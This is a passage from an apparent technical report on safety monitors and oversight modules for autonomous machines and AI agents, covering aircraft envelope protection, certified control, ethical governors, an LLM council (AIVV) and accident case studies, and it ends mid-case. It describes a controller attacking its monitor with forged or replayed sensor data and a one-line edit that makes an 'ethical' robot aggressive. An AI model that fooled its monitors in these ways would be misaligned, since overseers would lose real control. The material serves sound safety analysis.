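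In one of these tests, the aircraft behaved differently from its model. Guardrails was supposed to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 times the force of gravity (g). In the researchers' simplified model, which treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind, the load would stay in that range as long as the commands did. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails kept the commands in range, but the measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. The paper's claim that Guardrails satisfied the limits in all tests is true only if one allows for this small excess.

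An AI pilot can fly VISTA, although none did in these tests. Other researchers have designed monitors specifically for learned controllers. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the controller chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. The monitor predicts a critical quantity, such as an angle, one step ahead. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a simple controller takes over and the wait drops to its minimum. The designers set the threshold low enough that the simple controller still has its full strength when it takes over. Their proof about this fallback applies to a simplified, linear model, and only while commands stay below the machine's maximum.

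*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned controller with a conventional one and adds a filter that limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. In trials on a model of an F-18 fighter recovering from a loss of control, the combination gave the best overall trade-off. However, these limits don't by themselves keep an aircraft away from the ground.

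During flight testing, engineers don't yet know exactly how the aircraft will behave, so they can't calculate all its limits from a trusted model. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead calibrates a monitor statistically on simulated flights. The monitor alerts the test pilot, who decides how to respond. The alerts are only as reliable as the simulations are close to real flights. None of these newer designs has a service record comparable to that of Auto GCAS.

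### Checking that the certified limits still apply

A monitor's limits may become wrong after certification as parts wear out, sensors drift and surroundings change. Fisher and colleagues proposed self-certification in 2018 to detect when such changes take a machine outside its certified limits. In regulation, self-certification usually means that a manufacturer certifies its own product, and Fisher and colleagues regard the machine as checking itself on the manufacturer's behalf.

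The machine needs two descriptions to do this. The *self model* covers its components, such as sensors, arms and power supplies, and the expected behaviour of each. The *safety model* contains the limits and assumptions from the certification process. A decision-making program, which Fisher and colleagues call the agent, uses both. For example, when a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the agent can notify the operator, change the mission, ignore the sensor or rely on other sensors.

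In a longer example, an unmanned aircraft must send its status to the ground at least once a second. According to its self model, the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When health checks find damage to the antenna, the monitor infers that the aircraft can't send, and it reports a violation.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. If the antenna isn't working, the aircraft may be unable to send, unable to receive, or both. Fisher and colleagues allow for this in the next step, where the agent may find that only reception has failed and that the aircraft can still meet the requirement. If sending has failed too, the agent looks for another safe way to continue, with an emergency landing as the last resort. But the example shows that a small error in logic can make a monitor raise a false alarm, even with an accurate self model.

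Fisher and colleagues do not expect a system "to be able to re-certify itself". A machine can verify itself against certified limits that others have set, detect that it is leaving them and act to keep the problem from getting worse, but it can't approve new limits. If the delivery robot's brakes wear down, it can report that its certificate no longer covers it. Someone else has to decide whether a robot with weak brakes may keep working at half speed, unless the certifier approved that option in advance.

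The 2018 paper proposes an architecture and reports no trials. Engineers would initially write the monitors by hand, because certification documents are long and informal. They could then use a *model checker*, a program that explores every state of a model, to test whether the system stays safe when different components fail. Fisher and colleagues point out that current certification often assumes a finite list of hazards that people can identify beforehand, and that this assumption may not hold for autonomous systems. If the certifiers missed a hazard, the safety model will probably lack it too.

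### Why simple monitors need complex perception

To apply the braking rule, the delivery robot's monitor needs *d*, the distance to the nearest person. In a standard Simplex system, *d* comes from the same perception software that the main controller uses. If that software fails to detect someone under an umbrella, the monitor can calculate correctly and still let the robot drive at them. Jackson and colleagues argue that perception in driverless cars is more complicated and error-prone than control. A monitor that relies on unverified perception therefore leaves the more error-prone part of the system unchecked, even if the monitor itself is verified.

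A monitor should be *sensitive*, *tolerant* and *verifiable*. A sensitive monitor intervenes when it needs to across a wide range of conditions, and a tolerant one doesn't intervene otherwise. A monitor needs both properties, because it could be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening. A verifiable monitor is simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.

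Snow shows why it is hard to have all three. A lidar sensor measures distances by bouncing laser pulses off objects, and snowflakes reflect some of the pulses. A simple monitor might brake when more than 10 percent of the reflections come from nearby. It would miss a motorcycle that blocked fewer pulses than that, but with a lower threshold it might brake for snow on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would avoid both errors but could make the monitor too complex to verify.

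Existing systems involve different compromises. Automatic emergency braking relies on radar and may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe driving, uses the car's full perception system, so it can be both sensitive and tolerant, but the perception is probably too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues conclude that an ordinary monitor in a driverless car can't be sensitive, tolerant and verifiable at once. They support this with examples rather than a proof, so the conclusion could still turn out to be wrong if someone develops a simpler method of perception.

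### Evidence that a small program can check

Their alternative, certified control, leaves perception to the main controller but doesn't require the monitor to trust the result. The controller has to supply a certificate with each proposed action, much as a certifying program does with each answer. The certificate contains the action, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but can't alter them.

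Each lidar reading is evidence that nothing blocked the straight line between the sensor and the point of reflection. Before letting the car continue ahead, the monitor checks that every point in the certificate is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance. It also checks that the points span the whole lane and that the gaps between neighbouring points are within a set limit. Suppose the limit is 10 centimetres both horizontally and vertically. A box 30 centimetres wide and tall inside the stopping distance would block at least one of the lines and produce a point that is too close, so if all the points are far enough away, there is no such box.

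The controller can leave out points that it attributes to snow, as long as the remaining ones are close enough together. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out the branch's points, the gap between the remaining points is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

This removes the main flaw in the delivery robot's self-check, which was easier to pass when the detector missed someone. With a lidar certificate, missing a person doesn't help the controller pass, because it would need readings from behind the person, which the lidar doesn't have. The monitor also needs only a test for whether the path is clear, not a definition of a person. It can therefore check that a path is empty, even though no small program could check a camera-based detector's result that nobody is there.

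The sensors are still in the trusted base, along with the monitor, the low-level control and the actuators that move the car. If the lidar overestimated every distance, the controller and the monitor would make the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future monitor could have its own additional sensor.

### Trials with a model car and recorded drives

The researchers tested the lidar certificate on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the path was otherwise clear. They then changed the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificate and stopped the unsafe action.

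The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162, including library code. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used a theorem prover to check the argument about gaps for rows of up to about 100 points. *Certified Control*, an earlier account by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives 82 lines for the monitor. The researchers later simplified it, in part by making the controller sort the points before sending them. The car ran the initial version in the trials, so the proof covers a close variant of that code. The lidar readings were also unsigned, although timing tests suggested that signing and checking 100 points could take as little as 1.4 milliseconds.

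A second certificate contains a camera image and the controller's estimate of where the lane lines are. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then compares them with edges and bright marks in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that uses neural networks, the monitor caught several lane-detection errors, each of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But faded paint could make the monitor reject a real lane line, and other cars sometimes hid the lines. On the model car, the monitor rejected every false lane line that the researchers created with misplaced tape.

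The third certificate adds lidar, partly because Tesla cars had steered towards concrete barriers, apparently after mistaking bands of sunlight for lane lines. The researchers raised one strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like an ordinary lane line to the camera. The monitor rejected the tape because its lidar points weren't on the ground. But the monitor didn't check the controller's estimate of where the ground was, so the trusted base also included the ground-finding software, which was unreliable on steep or uneven roads.

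In a separate test with signed images, the controller attacked the monitor by proposing false lines, altering an image or its timestamp, sending old images, or sending nothing. The monitor detected all four simple attacks and ordered a stop whenever 0.8 seconds passed without a certificate.

These trials show that certified control can work, but they don't measure how often it would stop a real car unnecessarily. Checking a lane certificate also took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the researchers considered too slow for production. They regard the lane certificate as less trustworthy than the lidar one because a painted line marks a lane only by social convention, while a solid object physically blocks a laser.

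### Who sets the limits

Even a verified monitor only enforces the limits that people gave it. With one of the settings that Chow and colleagues describe, the lidar certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at a distance of 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles an hour, it only rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide. That would rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle, so the monitor could approve a path with a motorcyclist in it while applying its limits correctly.

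Designers could require smaller gaps, but the certificates would be larger and take longer to check. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Jackson and colleagues say that such limitations weaken the safety property without making it less credible. That is true, but protecting the motorcyclist requires the stronger property.

The certificate's parameters include the permitted gap and the stopping distance. Someone other than the controller has to set these values, because a controller that chose its own gap could get a certificate accepted with very few points.

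| Design | Where the limits come from | What the monitor relies on | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Designers' safe region and a model of the machine | Usually the main controller's perception | Simpler controller |
| Auto GCAS | Terrain and the aircraft's ability to recover | GPS and a stored map | Level the wings and pull up |
| Guardrails | Load, altitude and boundary limits set for each test | The aircraft's measurements of its own state | Level 180-degree turn |
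| Self-certification | Certification documents | The machine's sensors and health checks | Another way to continue, or an emergency landing |
| Certified control | Designers' safety argument and thresholds | The controller's choice of signed sensor readings | Block the action or substitute a safer one, such as stopping |

Auto GCAS has the least controversial limit, since almost everyone agrees that an aircraft should avoid hitting the ground. Its designers still had to decide how much protection to give up to reduce false alarms, and based that decision on how pilots had reacted to earlier systems. The delivery robot's 5-metre rule involves a harder choice between people with different needs.

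### When no safe fallback exists

A fallback must be able to put the machine in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can stop, fixed-wing aircraft can circle and spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. But a pilot can fly into a canyon that is too narrow to turn in and too steep to climb out of. A monitor can prevent that crash only if it intervenes while the aircraft can still turn or climb out.

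Stopping can be dangerous too. A car that stops in a motorway lane because the lane markings have faded may cause the kind of collision that stopping was meant to prevent. Jackson and colleagues accept that unnecessary interventions are a bigger problem when intervening is itself risky. They also don't consider handing control to a human driver a reliable solution, because people become less alert when they only have to watch.

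The guarantee also applies only to a machine that starts inside its recovery region. If someone steps out of a doorway 3 metres in front of the delivery robot, the robot has already broken the 5-metre rule. The monitor can still apply the brakes, but the earlier proof no longer covers the result.

On a busy pavement, the 5-metre rule may have no recovery region, because people can walk up to a robot that has already stopped. A program could discover this fault in the specification from the rule and a simple model of how people walk, before the robot left the depot. But the people on the pavement, not the program, would still have to choose the repair, such as letting the robot freeze when someone comes close or creep past at walking pace.

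## Proposed modules that judge whether a decision is the right one

A monitor that enforces the 5-metre rule will stop the delivery robot for a pedestrian, even if the robot then blocks the way for someone in a wheelchair. Several researchers have proposed adding an *oversight module*, a separate component that would take such consequences into account when reviewing a system's proposed decisions, and could refuse them or pass them to a person. Like any checker, the module needs a standard to judge by, and the proposals differ mainly in who supplies it and how much of the world the module has to predict to apply it.

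### A governor for weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin built one of the earliest prototypes for the military. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component, the governor, that tests a proposed lethal action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when its forces may fire) before the robot carries it out. Programmers have to translate both into logical constraints that a program can evaluate. When the governor intervenes, it notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator that the action may break a constraint.

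The standard therefore comes from lawmakers and commanders, who have a recognised claim to set it. The translation of that standard into code is harder to defend. A ban on firing near hospitals is easy to express if the robot has a good map. But the laws of war also forbid attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and somebody has to turn "excessive" into something a program can calculate. The governor then applies that person's reading of the law. The governor also relies on the robot's identification of the target, so it could approve an attack on a wedding party that the robot had misclassified as a convoy.

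A soldier may still be able to override the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from engaging targets illegally. That message would have little purpose if soldiers could never override the governor. Arkin did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use his design.

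### A robot that simulates the consequences

The governor compares an action with rules. The *consequence engine*, which Alan Winfield and his colleagues built in Bristol, instead predicts the result of each possible action. In Winfield, Blum and Liu's *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), the engine contains a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and anyone else nearby. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and can overrule the controller's choice.

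The paper gives the example of a robot and a person who are both heading towards a hole. The engine simulates four actions and rates the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the one least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and risks a low-speed collision, because every other action lets the person fall into the hole.

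Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for the person. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Every half-second, the engine could simulate about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds into the future. When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When the researchers added the stand-in, which could not detect the hole, the robot intercepted it every time and made it swerve away.

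They then added a second stand-in, so that two "people" approached the hole at about the same time. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) reports that the robot rescued one in 16 of 33 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 runs it rescued neither, although there was time to save one. Videos showed the robot start towards one stand-in, then turn towards the other and lose too much time to reach either. Many of the successes depended on chance, because small differences in starting positions and times sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other.

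The researchers had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two stand-ins. Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule, and he also wanted to test an evenly balanced dilemma. Whom to rescue is part of the question of purpose, but engineers could have prevented most of the 14 failures without answering it. If the robot had picked one stand-in at random and kept going, it could probably have saved that one, and nobody would prefer to lose both. The robot's rule applied to one moment at a time, and following it each time still led to the worst result over the whole run.

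In the trials, the robot also had to determine few of the facts itself. An external tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the researchers told the robot where the hole was. Its model of the world was fixed in advance, so it could not respond to changes in its surroundings. The stand-ins reliably swerved away from obstacles, which a frightened or distracted person might not. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that such engines rely on simplifying assumptions about how people move and where they intend to go.

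Engineers can verify part of this design. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield replaced the numerical scores with logical rules in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). The rules compare how severe each outcome is and whether a human or a robot suffers it. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that many ethical theories rank options in some way, so engineers can check that a program always picks the "least worst" one. Such a proof assumes the ranking is correct. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) says that researchers need expensive and careful experiments to find out whether the robot's ethical sense is correct.

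A small edit can also reverse the ranking. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a humanoid robot had information about which of two buttons would earn a reward, and it helped a second robot, standing in for a person, to press the right one. Changing one line of its code made it competitive or even aggressive. The robot still predicted consequences as well as before but judged them by a different standard, so anyone who can edit that line can override the standard that ethicists chose.

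### Guardians and risk estimates

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a broader role for oversight programs in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, an opinion article in the Communications of the ACM. Their *AI guardians* would watch over working AI systems, such as driverless cars, to check that they follow the law and "our values". In *Keeping AI Legal*, they argue that people need such programs to help them oversee AI. They also ask whether users should be able to override the systems being overseen, and connect the answer to the survival of the legal order.

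*Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a note in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that guardians might, for example, stop a weapon from relying on a single source of information or from targeting a school. People can write down both limits beforehand, and a guardian that enforced them would resemble Arkin's governor. "Our values" is a much vaguer standard, because a guardian would need a way to settle whose values count. The Etzionis present guardians as a subject for research and leave that work to others.

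*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a module called "Scientist AI" that would estimate risks without pursuing goals of its own. It would develop theories that explain what people have observed, and use them to answer questions about how likely something is. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

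The module would not have to commit itself to one theory. It could average over several, weighting each by how well the evidence supports it:

*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(theory, given the evidence) × *P*(harm, given the action and the theory)

Suppose the delivery robot's detector reports an empty pavement on a wet afternoon. The module gives a 95 percent probability to the theory that the report is right, in which case driving on has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone. It gives 5 percent to the theory that the detector misses people in the rain, in which case the chance is 4 in 100. The overall risk is about 1 in 500, nearly all of it from the less likely theory. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the module stops the robot.

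This handles the factual question better than trusting the detector, because the module allows for detector errors. But it helps only if the theory about rain is among those the module includes. The designers of the Thule radar had no theory about the moon, and averaging over the theories they did have would not have produced one. People would also have to define harm and choose the threshold. If they counted only injuries as harm, the module would register no harm when a robot kept a wheelchair user waiting. The paper sets out a research programme, so there are no trials of a finished guardrail to compare with Winfield's.

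### AIVV and its council of language models

In *AIVV* ("Agent-Integrated Verification and Validation"), Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that gives language models the jobs of a human validation team. They designed it for unmanned underwater vehicles. Engineers can need minutes or hours to work out whether an alarm from such a vehicle indicates a fault, and the researchers wanted to automate that work.

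A small neural network first predicts the vehicle's heading. A simple program raises an alarm if the measured heading differs from the prediction by more than a bound, which the researchers set so that about 95 percent of normal readings would fall within it. Some alarms come from noise or sharp turns, not faults, so every alarm goes to a "council" of three language-model agents, each with requirements written in ordinary language:

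- The *requirements engineer* checks whether the vehicle is within its operating limits.
- The *failure manager* checks how far the vehicle has deviated and whether it is recovering.
- The *system engineer* considers whether the prediction itself may be at fault, and can propose new settings for the vehicle's controller.

The council decides by two votes out of three whether the alarm is real. If the council dismisses it, two more agents recalibrate or retrain a copy of the detector. The copy replaces the original if it no longer raises the alarm on that reading. Otherwise, the council votes again.

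The test data came from three simulated missions, in which the vehicle hovered, followed a back-and-forth "lawnmower" pattern, or carried out a complex mission with irregular turns. Each mission provided 1,400 readings taken 20 milliseconds apart, or 28 seconds of data, and the test used 409 of those readings. The researchers inserted one fault at reading 1,200, an electrical sensor failure in the first two missions and a mechanical failure in the third. They ran each test 75 times with different random seeds and counted the runs in which the system correctly validated the failure.

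| Percentage of runs successful | Hovering | Lawnmower pattern | Complex mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector and council | 98.67 | 80 | 73.33 |
| Detector, council and retraining | 100 | 89.33 | 93.33 |

The council clearly improved on the detector, but it is harder to say by how much, because the success rates don't fit well with the accuracy that Kwon and colleagues report for individual readings. On the lawnmower pattern, accuracy was 99.4 percent before retraining, or two or three wrong labels out of 409, yet the detector alone never succeeded. On the complex mission, the full system succeeded in 93.33 percent of runs even though accuracy was only 84.7 percent, or about 63 wrong labels per run. The 75 runs also repeat the same three faults, so they provide little evidence about other faults.

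The results depend heavily on which model has which role. When the researchers moved the same five models between roles, the success rate fell from 100 percent to 93.33 percent in one arrangement and to between 44 and 56 percent in the other three. Of these four arrangements, only the one that reached 93.33 percent kept a GPT-OSS model as failure manager.

Kwon and colleagues also compare the council only with the detector alone, not with a single language model, a team of human engineers or an ordinary program. Their claim to have automated the work of human experts therefore goes beyond their evidence. An ordinary program is an obvious baseline because much of the checking is simple. According to the published prompts, the requirements engineer checks that the heading stays between −180 and 180 and changes by no more than 10 per step, and the failure manager compares the largest deviation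 with a fixed maximum. A program could make these comparisons in a few lines, and might also be able to test whether the vehicle is recovering.

### Whether the council validates anything

Kwon and colleagues use "validation" for deciding whether an alarm is a real fault, and "verification" for checking the vehicle's response against its tolerances. By this report's definitions, the response check is verification, and so is most of the alarm check, because the agents judge the vehicle against requirements the researchers gave them. This holds even when a requirement is written in English instead of code.

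To decide whether an alarm is real, the council has to answer a factual question, whether an odd reading reflects a failure or a sharp turn. It works from the same sensor record as the detector, so it can interpret the evidence differently but has no additional evidence.

None of the agents has the job of questioning the requirements. If a step is one 20-millisecond reading and the unit is degrees, a limit of 10 per step would let the vehicle spin at 500 degrees a second, which is more than one full turn. An experienced engineer might ask whether anyone meant to allow that. A model that reads requirements in ordinary language may have a better chance of flagging a strange one than a simple monitor that runs them as code, but Kwon and colleagues report no test with a faulty requirement.

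Retraining may also teach the system to ignore real faults. When the council dismisses an alarm, the system looks for a version of the detector that stays silent on the same reading. This removes a nuisance if the council was right, but if it was wrong, later faults of that kind might never reach the council. Kwon and colleagues keep the statistical setting within a fixed range, which limits the damage. They also discard copies of the detector that still raise the alarm, but this does not help, because a copy that has learned to accept the fault will pass.

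AIVV is also too slow to stop a vehicle from making a bad move. A full review can take about 6 seconds, during which 300 new readings arrive. On the complex mission, the system consulted the council about 227 times per run, and the slowest agent averaged 1.47 seconds per consultation. That agent alone took more than five minutes to review about eight seconds of data. The system produces labels, an updated detector and proposals for the controller. The researchers tried one of those proposals on the simulated vehicle as a proof of concept, and hope that a later version will apply them automatically.

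*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) gives language models a more modest role in testing drones. A developer might want to know whether a drone can track a missing person in a forested canyon. The models would turn that aim into simulated missions, explain failures by pointing to specific moments in the record, and suggest further tests, such as stronger gusts. The developer would treat all of this as proposals rather than verdicts, so someone could still notice that the test itself is wrong. The design is at an early stage and the paper reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that developers would notice.

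### Who checks the module, and how capable it must be

An oversight module may contain errors too, and adding a second module to check the first starts the regress of verifiers. Keeping the last checker small works fairly well for the part of Arkin's governor that evaluates constraints and for the rule that ranks outcomes in Winfield's robot, but less well for the parts that supply the facts. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield could verify how the robot chose between predicted outcomes, but this did not establish that the simulator's predictions were accurate.

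Ghanem adds that someone must be able to halt a system by a means that does not depend on anything the system shares with its checkers. A simple independent device could trigger the halt, but a person would have to choose its thresholds and answer for relying on it. The ability to halt the system limits the damage a faulty module can do, but does not help when the module's mistakes go unnoticed.

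A related objection is that a module must be as capable as the system it reviews. Checking that a list is sorted takes less skill than sorting it, but judging a decision often requires predicting its effects, which may be the hardest part of making the decision. Winfield's reviewer needed far more computing power than the robot's controller, and its simulator ran on a laptop because it was too demanding for the robot's small computer. Scientist AI would similarly have to know enough about the world to foresee harms that a very capable agent could cause. Its designers accept this and argue that a system can have that knowledge without goals.

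A less capable module can still be useful if it refuses whatever it cannot assess. The governor doesn't need to be a good military planner to reject an attack on a hospital. But people may switch off a module that refuses too many good actions, as pilots did with their warning systems.

### Whether the module has the same blind spots

A capable module may still miss the same things as the system it reviews. The AIVV council uses models from different developers, which should reduce the overlap, but all three agents see the same telemetry. Their votes are also not independent, because the system engineer's prompt makes the failure manager's findings its "primary signal", and in published logs the system engineer justifies its votes by citing one of the other agents. If one agent copies another's opinion, a majority of two may reflect only one judgement.

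In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for evidence of independent checking in public descriptions of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. They counted a checker as clearly independent only if it was separate from the component that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically qualify.

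The audit found clear evidence of an independent checker in only 4 of the 63 documents. In 36 others, the evidence was partial, often because a document mentioned a review without explaining what the reviewer relied on. Another 20 gave no clear evidence either way, 2 explicitly had no independent checker, and the question did not apply to 1. By contrast, 40 documents clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 described records of what it did.

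These figures measure what companies disclose. As Shi and DiFranzo stress, companies may have controls that they don't publish, and a published control may not work. The researchers also chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and one person did the main coding. The audit therefore shows that an outsider who read these documents could seldom tell whether an agent's checker was independent, but it can't show that only 6 percent of agents have independent checkers.

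Developers could respond to the objection by giving the module another source of information, such as a laser scanner for the delivery robot's reviewer. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a different model may still rely on the same incomplete record. They want developers to state who or what does the checking, which evidence it receives, how that evidence differs from the system's own, and what happens when a check fails. An outsider could then at least see where two components share a source.

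### Human reviewers who have seen the verdict

Many proposals send doubtful decisions to a person, on the assumption that the person will judge independently. Ghanem argues that the way people work with a machine can destroy that independence. Suppose a module approves 10 percent of unsafe decisions, and a human reviewer who works alone misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2 percent of unsafe decisions get past both. Now suppose the reviewer sees the module's approval first and accepts it without checking in 80 percent of cases. The reviewer, though no less skilled, then misses 84 percent of the module's mistakes, and 8.4 percent of unsafe decisions get past both, compared with 10 percent if there were no reviewer.

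The evidence for this effect is indirect. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those programmers were using the AI to help write code, not reviewing its verdicts. He also cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices stop checking automation that is usually right, and that training does little to prevent this. Ghanem's own prediction, that reviewers miss more of a machine's errors if they see its verdict before recording their own, has not yet been tested.

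Some remedies are promising. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form a judgement before seeing it. Parasuraman and Manzey report that experts became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied. Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers record their own judgement first, and that organisations occasionally insert known faults to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer never overrules a machine that is known to make mistakes, the review is probably a formality. Reviewers also need the original evidence, because a summary written by the system under review may leave out what the system missed.

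These precautions take time, which a reviewer may not have. Nobody could form an independent opinion about each swerve of the delivery robot before it happens. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person should decide in advance which actions a machine may take alone, and that these should mostly be actions it can undo. He developed this approach for software, where engineers can often restore an earlier version. The robot can back away from a pedestrian it has crowded, but it can't undo a collision, and Ghanem accepts that physical machines need separate treatment.

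## Accidents in which the internal checks passed and the purpose failed

Most oversight modules are still prototypes, but aircraft, rockets and cars already rely on simpler internal checks. After a crash, investigators can often work out from the machine's recorders what it measured, what its software inferred and what it did next. Their reports include cases in which a check worked as designed and still contributed to the accident.

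### A landing that did not count

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Earlier aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew of the Airbus A320 flew about 20 knots faster than normal, the most Lufthansa's manual allowed. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft also had a tailwind well above its 10-knot limit. The tower's wind readings were out of date, and the crew did not react to the wind display in the cockpit.

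An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that cut lift and press the wheels onto the ground. Opening the spoilers fully or reversing the engines in flight could be disastrous, so the software locks both until it has evidence of a landing. Let *L* and *R* be the loads on the left and right main landing legs, and *v*ₗ and *v*ᵣ the speeds of their wheels. The conditions were:

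- spoilers: *L* and *R* both at least 6,300 kg, or *v*ₗ and *v*ᵣ both above 72 knots;
- reversers: *L* and *R* both at least 6,300 kg.

The pilot banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, and the left leg did not compress for another nine seconds. During that time neither condition held. The crew thought both legs were down and tried to brake, but they could not override the lock. The spoilers and reversers began to work only when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds more. The aircraft slid on the wet surface, left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

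The Commission's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. Once braking began, the aircraft slowed by about 2.1 metres per second squared on average. At that rate, stopping from 170 knots at first contact would have taken about 1,820 metres, and the aircraft had 2,030 metres of runway left. Prompt braking might therefore have kept it on the runway, although the brakes would probably have worked less well at the higher speed.

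The investigators found no fault in the aircraft, and its sensors correctly showed that the left leg was not compressed. The weakness was in the specification, which defined a landing by the load or wheel speed on both legs, so a single light touchdown could disable the spoilers and the reversers together. The pilots did need to brake, although they wrongly thought that both legs were down.

The Commission still named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the crew continued a fast landing in a strong tailwind when they could have gone around. It listed the design as a factor in their actions and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

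### Two guidance units with one assumption

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's movements, one active and one on standby. Both ran the same software, which engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

About 37 seconds into the flight, the software in each unit tried to convert a value called the horizontal bias into an integer format that could not hold it. The software detected the error, reported it and shut down its processor, as the specification required for any such error. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes the two failures as simultaneous. BTW Media reports that the active unit failed 72 milliseconds after the other.

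The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. It read a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore off its boosters, and it destroyed itself.

Unlike the delivery robot's self-check, this check raised an alarm, and the error it found was real. The response to the alarm caused the loss. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to a healthy one. That plan fails when both units run the same flawed software. The Board describes the result as the loss of two healthy pieces of equipment.

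Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this belief against flight data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

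The calculation also had no use after lift-off. It was part of a function that aligned the unit on the launch pad. Ariane 4's designers had kept this function running into the flight so that crews could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this feature, but its engineers preferred not to change software that had worked.

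Testing did not expose the problem because the tests had the same omission. The Board says that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have revealed the failure, but the supplier's specification did not include the trajectory needed for such a test. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units. The Board accepted the reasons for this substitution as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had validated the units for Ariane 5. As with the moon at Thule, the engineers' model lacked a relevant fact, but here they knew the fact and chose to leave it out.

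The fault therefore lay mainly in the specification, which omitted the trajectory and required a shutdown. A false assumption about the flight made the error possible, and the backup failed too because it ran the same software. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead of stopping. It also recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show otherwise, the opposite of the assumption it found in the Ariane programme.

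### The wrong kind of collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A pedestrian who was crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

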